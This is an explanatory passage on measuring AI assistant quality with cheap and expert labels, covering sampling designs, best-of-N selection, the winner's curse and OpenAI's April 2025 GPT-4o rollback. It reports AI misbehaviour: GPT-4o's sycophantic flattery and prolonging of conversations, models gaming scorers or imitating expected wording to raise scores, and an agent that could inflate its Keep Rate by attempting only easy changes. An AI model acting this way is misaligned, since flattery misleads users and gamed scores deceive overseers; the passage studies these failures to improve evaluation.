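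So far, every scored conversation has had the same chance of expert review. If the judge is reliable on password resets but poor on refund disputes, the company can learn more by sending mostly disputes to the experts. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how much more often to label the difficult cases, given both prices.

A cheap rater scores every case. A random draw then sends case *x* to the expensive rater with probability π(*x*). With *G* for the cheap score and *H* for the expensive label, the case contributes *G* to the average if only the cheap rater sees it, and otherwise:

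*G* + (*H* − *G*)/π(*x*)

Dividing by π(*x*) reweights for unequal chances of selection, as in the five-step method. If the expensive label is 0.65 below the cheap score and the case has a one-in-five chance of review, the correction is −3.25 when the case is reviewed and zero when it isn't, which averages −0.65.

If every case has the same probability, the best one is:

π = √[(*c*(G)/*c*(H)) × error/(variance of *H* − error)]

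Here *c*(G) and *c*(H) are the two prices, and *error* is the average of (*H* − *G*)². For a calibrated judge, this formula is the same square-root law, and it gives 8% for configuration A. When the error is about as large as the variance of *H*, it is best to drop the cheap rater and buy expensive labels for every case. If A's judge were not calibrated, it would meet this condition, because its raw verdicts add more noise than information.

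If the probability of getting an expensive label can vary by case, it should be proportional to the square root of the case's expected squared error, and the most doubtful cases should always get one. Suppose the calibrated judge has an expected squared error of 0.01 on the 80% of conversations that are routine and 0.25 on the 20% that are difficult. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.5, so the company should label difficult conversations at five times the rate of routine ones. With 180 labels, that means labeling 80 routine conversations and 100 difficult ones. Simple random sampling would need about 320 labels for the same precision.

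The gain is negligible for configuration A. The calibrated judge predicts acceptance rates of 65% after a pass and 20% after a fail, giving expected squared errors of 0.23 and 0.16. The company would label passed conversations only 1.2 times as often as failed ones, and the variance due to labelling would fall by less than 1%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their policies on real data, including comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. The expensive label was the majority of ten verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict it. They chose the policy's settings using comparisons of other models. To reach a typical error of 0.05, the varying policy needed about 40% of the budget needed with expensive labels alone. It needed about 50% on a subset containing only the cases with the most and least certain cheap scores.

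Most of the saving on the full set came from combining the two raters, since a single fixed probability did almost as well as a varying one. The same was true when people judged whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a document. Varying the probability had a clear advantage only on the subset chosen for its mix of easy and hard cases. With no related data to learn from, the researchers first had to buy expensive labels for 200 cases to estimate the settings, and the gains were smaller. A company planning to buy 200 labels in total would have spent its whole budget on that step.

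Simple random sampling does about as well as varying each conversation's chance of review when the judge's errors are spread evenly, when nobody can predict where they occur, or when the budget is small. It is also safer. If the company gives a seemingly easy conversation a 1% chance of review and the judge turns out to be wrong about it, that error counts a hundred times. Setting a minimum probability limits this but reduces the saving.

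### One verdict on many cases or several on few

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that having three experts read each conversation and taking a majority vote to reduce mistakes is usually a poor use of money when the aim is to find the better of two classifiers (systems that sort cases into two groups). The support company has this aim when it chooses between two LLM judges by checking which one agrees more often with experts.

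Suppose each expert is right with probability *q* and one judge is more accurate than the other by a margin ε. Mistakes in the labels shrink the expected gap between the judges' scores to (2*q* − 1)ε. A majority of three experts is right with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which enlarges the observed gap by a factor of:

1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

This is never more than 1.5. But three votes per case leave a third as many cases, which raises the standard error by a factor of about √3, or 1.73, and that increase outweighs the gain from voting.

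For example, suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and the other 85%, with independent errors, and each expert is right 80% of the time. With one expert verdict on each of 900 conversations, the company would pick the better judge about 95% of the time. With three verdicts on each of 300 conversations, it would pick the better judge about 89% of the time.

Dorner and Hardt prove that a single label per case is best for any odd number of votes, once the budget is large enough. They conjecture that it holds for every budget, and a numerical search over more than four billion combinations found no exception. The proof depends on several assumptions:

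- Labellers err independently, and on each case a labeller is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Where the two classifiers disagree, labels are at least as accurate on the cases the better one gets right as on those it gets wrong.
- Differences in difficulty between cases don't make voting especially helpful to the better classifier.
- Unlabelled cases cost almost nothing.

The second assumption can fail if the worse classifier has learned the labellers' mistakes, for example because its training data included part of the test set. That classifier may then score higher on single labels, however many the company buys, while majority votes can put the better one ahead. Voting can't correct an error that most experts share, because this theory defines the correct label as the one most labellers would give. Dorner and Hardt leave open whether it would be worth asking a third person only when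 the first two disagree.

A similar result holds for estimating a configuration's acceptance rate. Suppose the company buys 400 verdicts on B. If each covers a different conversation, the standard error is 2.4 points. If two experts instead read each of 200 conversations and agree about as well as the pair described earlier (a kappa of 0.54), the standard error is about 3.0 points, because the second verdict on a conversation partly repeats the first.

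Measuring agreement and finding unclear criteria still require double review, so Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item on a small initial sample, then one per item once the instructions are settled. They also make an exception to single labeling for estimating a classifier's exact accuracy, because noisy labels distort measured accuracy as well as shrinking the measured gap between classifiers.

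Several reviews per case can also be worthwhile when the cases are expensive. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model use for each AI-written research paper. If a reviewer charged $300 and agreement were again about 0.54, roughly three reviewers per paper would give the most precise average for a given budget. At the support company, logged conversations are free, so one reviewer is enough for most of them.

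### Labels that could change the decision

A more precise estimate helps the company only if it might change what the company ships. Suppose the company's past comparisons suggest that A leads B by μ = 3 points on expert acceptance, with a standard deviation of τ = 8 points around that guess. Without further evidence it would ship A, so it gains from expert labels only if they lead it to switch to B.

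At $5 per acceptable answer and 1,000 conversations a day, one point of acceptance is worth $50 a day, or $5,000 if the configuration stays in use for 100 days. If new labels measure the gap with standard error *SE*, the company's best estimate will move by a random amount with standard deviation:

*s* = τ² / √(τ² + *SE*²)

The average gain from being able to switch, in points of acceptance, is then:

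*s* × φ(μ/*s*) − μ × Φ(−μ/*s*)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a value.

| Expert labels per configuration | Cost | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,000 | $4,300 | $3,300 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 200 | $4,000 | $7,400 | $3,400 |
| 400 | $8,000 | $8,400 | $400 |

The best purchase is about 100 labels per configuration, even though the 95% interval would extend about 13 points either side of the estimated gap and might well include zero. Going from 200 to 400 labels costs $4,000 and adds about $900 of benefit. Perfect knowledge of the gap would be worth about $9,600, so the company should never spend more than that on labels for this decision.

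If the company had instead expected A to lead by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3, perfect knowledge would be worth less than $2. A single $10 label would be a waste of money for this choice, though it might still help find faults or calibrate the judge for later comparisons.

These figures depend on the initial guess, and a company that is too confident in its judge will buy too few labels. It can reduce this risk by buying a small batch first and updating the guess. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) studies how the cost of choosing between models depends on when labelling stops, which cases are labelled first and how large an error the team will tolerate. A team that checks for significance after every batch needs a test that allows for repeated checks, as it does when monitoring for drift.

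Delay also reduces a label's value. If the company ships A while it waits and gets perfect knowledge on day 60, it can benefit from switching for only 40 of the 100 days, and the $9,600 falls to about $3,800.

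## Changing decisions without retraining

Once the company has expert verdicts, it can rerun each of its decision rules with them in place of the old label.

| Decision | What the company recomputes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which configuration to ship | Each configuration's average label | Labels from every configuration, or a calibration that has passed an audit on each |
| Where to set a threshold | The chance of a bad outcome at each score | Labels for cases on both sides of the threshold, especially close to it |
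| Whether to send a case to another model or a person | The difference in outcome between the two routes, for each type of case | Labels from both routes on similar cases, ideally assigned at random |
| Which of several drafts to send | Each draft's predicted label | Labels for the drafts that score highest, and an A/B test of the replies users receive |
| Whether to roll back | The gap between the live version and the previous one | A random group of users still on the previous version |

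How much checking a decision needs depends partly on the stakes. Landesberg and Narayan would let a team postpone the audit during low-stakes exploration but would require it before a deployment, for comparisons over time, and whenever the configurations are close.

### Moving an escalation threshold

Suppose the company's software gives each conversation a risk score from 0 to 1 and passes the riskiest ones to a human colleague. Escalating a conversation costs $5 in staff time. A mishandled one, in which the customer loses money or acts on wrong information, costs $20 to put right. (This is a stricter standard than an expert rejecting the reply.) If people handle every escalated conversation correctly and *p* is the chance that the assistant would mishandle it, the company should escalate when:

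20*p* > 5, or *p* > 25%

The company has no direct record of mishandling, so it first used "user asked for a person" as the label. It later had experts review conversations from a trial period in which the assistant answered everyone.

| Risk score | Conversations per day | User asked for a person | Experts found mishandling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 500 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 250 | 8% | 18% |
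| 0.4–0.6 | 150 | 17% | 35% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 70 | 34% | 55% |
| Above 0.8 | 30 | 60% | 75% |

The chance that a conversation is mishandled reaches 25% at a risk score of about 0.6 under the old label, but at about 0.4 under the experts' verdicts. The two differ because many customers who got a wrong answer believed it and never asked for a person. The assistant and the risk score are unchanged, but 150 more conversations a day now go to staff. Escalating them costs $750 and avoids an expected $1,050 in mishandling, so the company saves an expected $300 a day.

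The decision depends almost entirely on the 35% figure. With 100 expert verdicts from that band, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 44%, which narrowly excludes 25%. Those verdicts cost $1,000, which the company recovers in four days. A simple random sample would need about 670 reviews to include 100 from the band, so the company should sample the band more heavily.

The 25% rule also assumes that people never make mistakes. If staff would mishandle 10% of these conversations, escalation is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 35%, and the company gains nothing by moving the threshold. It also gains nothing if staff can take only 100 escalations a day, because both labels rise with the risk score and staff would get the same 100 conversations under either. To improve its decisions, the company would then need a better risk score.

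Moving the threshold removes some of the evidence about where it should be. The assistant no longer answers conversations that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the company can't see whether it has become better at them. One remedy is to leave a random 5% of them with the assistant. At seven or eight conversations a day and an expected loss of $2 each, this costs about $15 a day.

### Routing by benefit instead of risk

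Rerouting the riskiest conversations doesn't always improve them. A customer whose parcel is lost, for example, may be badly served whoever answers. Suppose a stronger model costs $0.40 more per conversation. It cuts mishandling of technical faults from 20% to 15%, which saves $1.00 per conversation, and of password resets from 3% to 2%, which saves $0.20. The company should send the stronger model only the technical faults, since only they save more than the extra $0.40. To work this out, the company needs labels on how both models handle both types of conversation.

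Yang and colleagues computed a rule of this kind for *The Boston Globe*'s discounts, using predicted three-year revenue as the label. The rule gave a discount to 21% of subscribers, with a predicted gain of $40 per subscriber over three years (95% interval $10 to $75). It offered discounts to many of the subscribers most likely to cancel, but also to an even larger share of some groups very unlikely to cancel, whom targeting by risk alone would have missed.

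In a second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers and six possible offers, the researchers built continued testing into the rule. They resampled the first experiment's data many times, recomputed the rule each time, and set each subscriber's chance of getting an offer to the share of recomputed rules that favoured making one. Subscribers whose best treatment was clear mostly got it, while treatment varied more among the doubtful cases, which provided new evidence. The updated rule assigned almost everyone to no offer, a thank-you email or one of the two smallest discounts. Because some of the data suggested that subscribers' responses had changed since the first experiment, the researchers based the update on the second experiment alone.

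### Advertising load at Google

Showing more ads on a search page usually raises revenue in a short test. Over months, though, people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, an effect Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. People who see good ads learn to pay more attention to ads.

A long A/B test alone can't isolate what users learn from earlier advertisements. Users shown more advertisements click differently both because today's page is different and because of what they learned from earlier pages. The effect of today's page is much larger, and it changes with the season and with other updates. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) isolated the learning by showing both groups the same advertisements after a treatment that typically lasted about three months. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come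 from earlier exposure.

To track the learning over time, they added another experiment. Each day they showed the new version, for that day only, to a new random set of browsers from a pool that normally saw the standard page. They compared these browsers with ones that had been shown the new version for weeks. Both sets saw the same kind of page that day, so a difference in clicking again reflected learning. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

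The team then built a model to predict the long-run effect from measurements available early. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main drivers were the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they linked to. The model had to be simple because each long study supplied only one data point. It did not cover changes to the page's visual design.

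As a result, in 2011 Google gave users' satisfaction after a click more weight in the formula that determines which ads appear and in what order. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and for the business, but their summary gives no revenue figures.

A longer horizon can reverse the decision about how many advertisements to show. If a page carries 10% more advertisements and users eventually click on each one 12% less often, total clicks fall by about 3% (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97). At Pandora, by contrast, more advertising still raised the total number of advertisements heard, so using the better label doesn't always mean showing fewer advertisements.

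Newer systems adjust the amount of advertising continuously. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) report on one that served 22.3 million users and achieved a better trade-off between revenue and conversions (such as purchases) than fixed settings. Neither measure shows whether users slowly learned to ignore the advertisements.

### Code that users keep

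Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, tunes the prompts, tools and other software around models it mostly buys from other companies. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes A/B tests that compare versions of this software on later outcomes. One outcome is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes still in the user's project after fixed intervals. Another is the user's satisfaction, which a language model judges from their next message. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report probably was not.

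Based on these labels, the team dropped at least one promising idea, a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, because it made a negligible difference to quality. Cursor also maintains an offline test built from its own engineers' sessions, so it can check a change before users see it.

Heule and Katz publish no Keep Rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the measure predicts good work. Users may keep bad code they haven't examined. An agent could also raise its Keep Rate by attempting only small, safe changes, so the team would need to track how much work the agent completes as well as how much of it users keep.

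The team relies on faster signals for rollbacks. It gets an alert when any tool's rate of unexplained errors passes a fixed limit, or when ordinary errors rise well above the usual level for that tool and model. An alert can catch a broken tool within hours, but a gradual loss of quality may appear only in slower labels. By then, comparing this month with last month mixes the new version's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. If the support company keeps 5% of its customers on the old version after each launch, it can make a fair comparison when the slower labels arrive.

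Rolling back a change restores the old configuration at once, but users may not return to their old behaviour as quickly. Google's two groups of users still clicked differently after both got the same page. A team that judges a rollback by its first week may therefore underestimate the benefit.

### Choosing among a chatbot's replies

A system can also draft several answers and send the one that scores highest, a method called *best-of-N*. A new label changes which draft gets sent. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

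The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, a six-billion-parameter language model that the company had already fine-tuned on novels. Its weights stayed fixed during the comparison. The company trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, to score replies. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

Chai trained three scorers on labels taken from ordinary use. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The company gave separate groups of new users the chatbot with one of the scorers or with none, and followed them for 30 days. Its retention tests use groups of at least 10,000 users.

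| Scorer's label | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the chatbot without a scorer, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best result would raise that to about 13%. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the bottom two rows could be due to chance, but the low figure for "user continues" is less likely to be.

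The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Chai normally screens scorers by conversation length over about twelve hours and runs the retention test only on those that beat the previous best. The "doesn't ask for a new reply" scorer would probably have failed that screen, even though it raised retention twice as much as the scorer that would have passed.

Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating, four stars, 84% of the time. A scorer trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. The lower cut-off apparently helped the scorer avoid bad replies, which mattered more than finding excellent ones.

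The researchers stayed with four drafts. Going to sixteen lengthened conversations by another 13.6% but quadrupled the cost of generating replies. When they added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter.

All of these labels measure engagement, which can come from habit or dependence, and Irvine and colleagues measured nothing about whether users were better off. The paper is good evidence that changing the selection label changes what users do, and no evidence that the change benefited them. (It also still contains placeholders where a few figures should be.)

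### Answers the system never produces

Selection only works on what the system generates. *Best-of-N* amounts to extracting a good answer from the range of answers a model already gives, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) puts the problem. If each draft has an independent chance *q* of being good, the chance that at least one of *N* drafts is good is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With *q* at 20%, four drafts give a 59% chance of at least one good draft, and sixteen give 97%. With *q* at 0.1%, sixteen drafts give only 1.6%. These are upper limits because they assume that the scorer always recognises a good draft. If the assistant has never seen the company's new refund policy, all sixteen drafts will probably be wrong in the same way, so they are not independent. The company can fix that without retraining by adding the policy to the prompt.

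### The winner's score is too high

Suppose the company tries ten prompts, has experts review 100 conversations from each, and ships the prompt with the highest acceptance rate. Each rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The winner is probably one of the better prompts, but it probably also had a lucky sample, so its measured acceptance rate is higher than its true rate. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

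If the prompts' true rates vary with a standard deviation *s*, and the measurements add independent error with a standard deviation *e*, the expected true lead is:

true lead = measured lead × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With *s* at 3 points and *e* at 5, the highest-scoring of ten prompts will appear to beat the average of the ten by about 9 points, but only about 2.4 of those points are real. That prompt is still the company's best available choice, but the company will overestimate its benefit if it uses the 9 points to decide whether the prompt justifies a higher running cost.

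Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions while their weights stayed fixed. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small test set. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 other questions. The final instruction's test-set score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements.

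Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. Larger test sets produced better instructions for sorting questions by type, but not for school mathematics. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh data therefore corrects the reported gain more reliably than it improves the choice of instructions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds much the same on public leaderboards, where a correction reduces the winner's inflated score but nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

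The fresh data should come from the chosen configuration itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average, its data come from a randomised experiment, and the analyst tests it on held-out records. The model's recommended setting is still an extreme one, where the predicted result is nearly the best achievable but the true result is zero. Few of the records come from settings near that extreme, so the error there has little effect on the average accuracy.

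### When more drafts make the answer worse

A score can also be systematically wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant bias again leaves the ranking unchanged. An error tied to some feature of the answers is dangerous because selection will favor that feature. The paper cites a rewritten prompt that raised a model's score for reasoning quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned from the prompt to imitate the expected wording, but it identified defects no more precisely.

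Suppose that 60% of the support assistant's drafts are good, 38% are plainly bad, and 2% contain a confident false promise. The scorer always ranks good drafts above plainly bad ones, but it ranks drafts with a false promise highest. The customer gets a good reply only if at least one of the *N* drafts is good and none contains a false promise, which has probability 0.98^*N* − 0.38^*N*.

| Drafts per reply | Customer gets a good reply | Customer gets a false promise |
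|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 8% |
| 16 | 72% | 28% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |

The average score of the chosen draft increases with each row of the table. The scorer would also pass a standard check, since it ranks a good draft above a bad one 95% of the time.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why such checks can miss the problem. Let *u* be a draft's position in the scorer's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and *Q*(*u*) the average true quality of drafts at that position. The average quality of the chosen draft is then:

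*V*(*N*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

As *N* grows, the weight *N* *u*^(*N*−1) concentrates near *u* = 1. With 64 drafts, the chosen one comes from the top 1% of the ranking about half the time, yet a scorer's accuracy in that region hardly affects its average accuracy. More drafts can reduce quality only if *Q* decreases somewhere, and for large *N* the effect depends mainly on *Q* near the top of the ranking.

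Whether quality eventually falls as the scorer chooses from more drafts depends on the scorer's errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to quality, a very high score remains good evidence of a good answer, and more drafts keep helping. If huge errors are fairly common, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and quality eventually falls back to that of a random draft. If errors are largest for bad answers, quality can end up below that of a random draft. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

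The decline seems to be uncommon at moderate numbers of drafts. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and scorer on public data, with 32 drafts per question, and found few failures, all in code generation. In a separate mathematics test, where the scorer saw the drafts without the questions, accuracy peaked at 4 drafts and had fallen 6 points (95% interval 3 to 9) by 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the same scorer also saw the questions. None of these tests shows what happens with more drafts than the researchers generated.

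A company can check its own scorer by having experts label the drafts it ranks highest, because a random sample of 200 drafts would contain only about two from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues use half of the labelled data to choose a limit on *N* and the other half to confirm that the limit helps. Software could verify the answers they used as labels, so a company that depends on $10 expert verdicts would pay much more for the same check.

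Softer selection, an alternative to a limit, chooses at random among the high-scoring drafts instead of always taking the top one. This makes a single overrated draft less likely to win. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, found that this helped modestly with 75 candidates, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports better results from a more pessimistic scoring rule, under which quality kept improving as *N* grew. Both methods reduce the harm from a faulty label but don't correct the label itself.

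### When retraining is the better remedy

Retraining makes more sense when good answers are rare even with a better prompt or access to the right documents. It can also be cheaper at scale. If three extra drafts add $0.03 to each conversation, the support company spends about $11,000 a year on them at 1,000 conversations a day. Training the assistant to give the preferred answer first would avoid the delay and most of that cost.

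However, retraining doesn't repair a faulty label. A model trained on the scores that favour false promises would learn to make more of them, much as GPT-4o may have learned to flatter from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Irvine and colleagues treated selection as a first step towards training the chatbot itself. Starting with selection makes mistakes easier to reverse. If a new label turns out to reward the wrong replies, a team can switch off the scorer the same day, whereas after retraining it would have to restore the old weights and repeat any good changes made since.

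## Whether successive labels approach the true objective

The support company has already replaced two of its labels. Experts' verdicts took over from the judge's scores for choosing a configuration, and experts' findings of mishandling took over from "user asked for a person" for setting the escalation threshold. If each replacement brings the company closer to what it wants, it only has to keep going. That argument has four premises:

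- The company has a true objective, which stays the same while the labels change.
- Of any two labels, one lies closer to that objective.
- Each new label corrects the faults of the last, so it is the closer one.
- Decisions improve as the labels get closer.

All four can hold when the objective is simple. If the company wants refunds to reach customers, it can base its labels first on the assistant's statement that it sent the money, then on the payment system's record, and finally on the customer's bank statement. Each label catches errors that the previous one missed. Nobody disputes what it means for a refund to arrive, but most of an assistant's other tasks are harder to define.

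### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine language model practitioners evaluate a prompt that extracted names from tweets. A tool suggested criteria, asked the participants to grade outputs as good or bad, and selected automatic checks that matched their grades. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to see outputs to work those criteria out, so their criteria changed. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

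Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two also twice gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This made the labels less faithful, although consistency is normally good practice in labelling.

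Criteria drift is compatible with a stable objective if people are only discovering what they wanted all along. It is a bigger problem if the outputs change what people want, and relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" looks more like such a change. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more grading would have settled the criteria, and they compare grading to a court, where new cases keep raising new questions. Their study had only nine participants, who had little time and worked on a task that was not their own. People evaluating their own product might have firmer views.

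The company can test whether its assistant is shaping its experts' standards. It randomly divides the experts into two groups, shows one group 50 conversations from A and the other 50 from B, and asks each group to write criteria. Both groups then grade the same new set of conversations. If the group that started with A accepts more confident promises, A's replies have shifted the standard that experts apply to A.

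### People who want different things

Even when criteria stay fixed, people can interpret them differently. All the participants in the tweet study wanted no hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both participants the same check, which matched only the second person's grades.

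A vote doesn't necessarily produce a common objective either. Suppose the company has a third configuration, C, and its customers fall into three equal groups. One group ranks the configurations A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two-thirds of customers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every customer has a stable objective, but a company that always switched to whatever the majority preferred would go round in circles. (Averaging ratings avoids the circle, but only by assuming that one customer's four stars mean the same as another's.)

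### When retention and experts disagree

In the running example, retention favours A by 2 points and the experts favour B by 9. Retention has the longer horizon and expert review the more careful judgment, so neither label is closer to the objective in every respect. Which one is closer overall depends on how much the company values each result. For every 100 customers with one conversation each, B gives 9 more acceptable conversations and A keeps 2 more customers. A is the better choice if keeping a customer is worth more than 4.5 acceptable conversations, or $22.50 at the earlier value of $5 each. (This assumes that the $5 leaves out any effect on retention, which would otherwise count twice.)

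More labels would make the estimates of the two gaps more precise, but they would not supply that exchange rate. They could still help explain the conflict. If experts read the conversations of customers who stayed with A, they might find promises that have not yet proved false, and retention measured later may then favour B. Or they might find that they had been rejecting replies over a minor rule that customers don't care about, which would be a reason to change their criteria.

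### Chains of agreement

Teams usually check a new label against the one it replaces. Each check can pass while the labels gradually move away from the first one. Suppose an assistant's replies can be agreeable or blunt, and accurate or inaccurate. The invented figures below show how many percentage points above or below average each of four configurations scores on three successive labels.

| Configuration | Thumbs-up | Return within a week | Expert acceptance |
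|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable and accurate | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Agreeable and inaccurate | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Blunt and accurate | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Blunt and inaccurate | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Thumbs-up correlates with return visits at 0.32, and return visits correlate with expert acceptance at 0.32. But thumbs-up correlates with expert acceptance at −0.8, and the configuration with the most thumbs-up is the one experts like least.

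In general, if the first label has correlation *r* with the second, and the second has correlation *s* with the third, the correlation between the first and third can be as low as:

*rs* − √[(1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)]

When *r* and *s* are equal, they must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation. Longer chains need higher correlations between successive labels. With five labels, each correlated 0.9 with the next, the correlation between the first and the last can be as low as −0.23. If each step only adds unrelated error, it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

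A negative correlation with the first label may be welcome, since the first label may have been bad. But by the same arithmetic, a label that agrees fairly well with a faithful predecessor can still be unfaithful to the true objective. The company should therefore compare each new label with every earlier one on the same past experiments and investigate any large disagreement.

### When a closer label gives a worse decision

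If the experts' rates are again taken as the truth, A's rate is 56% and B's is 65%. An old label that overstates both by 20 points gives 76% and 85%. These equal errors cancel when the company compares the two configurations, so it correctly ships B. A new label gives the correct 56% for A but 55% for B, which is 10 points too low. The new label is closer to the truth for both configurations, yet it leads the company to ship A because its error lowers only B's rate.

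Better labels also often don't change the decision. In Netflix's tests, for example, waiting two months instead of two weeks seldom changed the verdict. Sigerson and colleagues note that launch decisions often depend on costs and benefits that the metrics leave out, and that managers may reasonably adjust a forecast when they know how a new experiment differs from past ones. A metric closer to the true objective then changes only part of what managers consider.

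These objections don't refute the weaker claim that the company only needs to find and remove errors large enough to reverse a particular decision, even if its successive labels never converge on the objective.

### The release and rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI had several labels for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and they conflicted. According to the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

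Looking past the immediate rating to whether users came back would therefore not have prevented the mistake. Both labels favoured HH, and only the testers' judgment counted against it. (Daily return during a short test is still a long way from retention over several months.)

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, avoiding sycophancy was already one of OpenAI's objectives. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but no test before deployment measured it.

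OpenAI later called the release of HH the wrong decision, but GG, the March version it restored, was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. However, GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but did not resolve the conflict between labels.

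The training history also suggests that the benefits of successive corrections don't always accumulate. OpenAI reports that several changes, including the use of thumbs ratings, each looked beneficial separately but may together have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week, and they proposed different remedies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account, three days later, called for more careful judgment. It promised to give testers' judgment more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and offer an optional early trial in which interested users could give direct feedback.

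The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. That is reasonable in hindsight, but one launch isn't enough to judge how reliable the testers are. OpenAI would also need to count the updates that made testers uneasy and then caused no trouble. It had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

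Later events don't show steady progress toward one objective either. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Outside psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

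When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, some users protested that its newest model wasn't on the same wavelength. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, still used GPT-4o every day. Replacing it was an improvement by the psychiatrists' standard but a loss by these users' standard. More accurate measurement against either standard would not resolve that disagreement.

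### The assumption that an audit cannot test

Landesberg and Narayan state the missing link openly. Let *Y* be the better label and *Y*\* the verdict that people would reach after ideal deliberation. Their method assumes that, for any question and answer, the two are equal on average. For one configuration, the full error of a calibrated score is:

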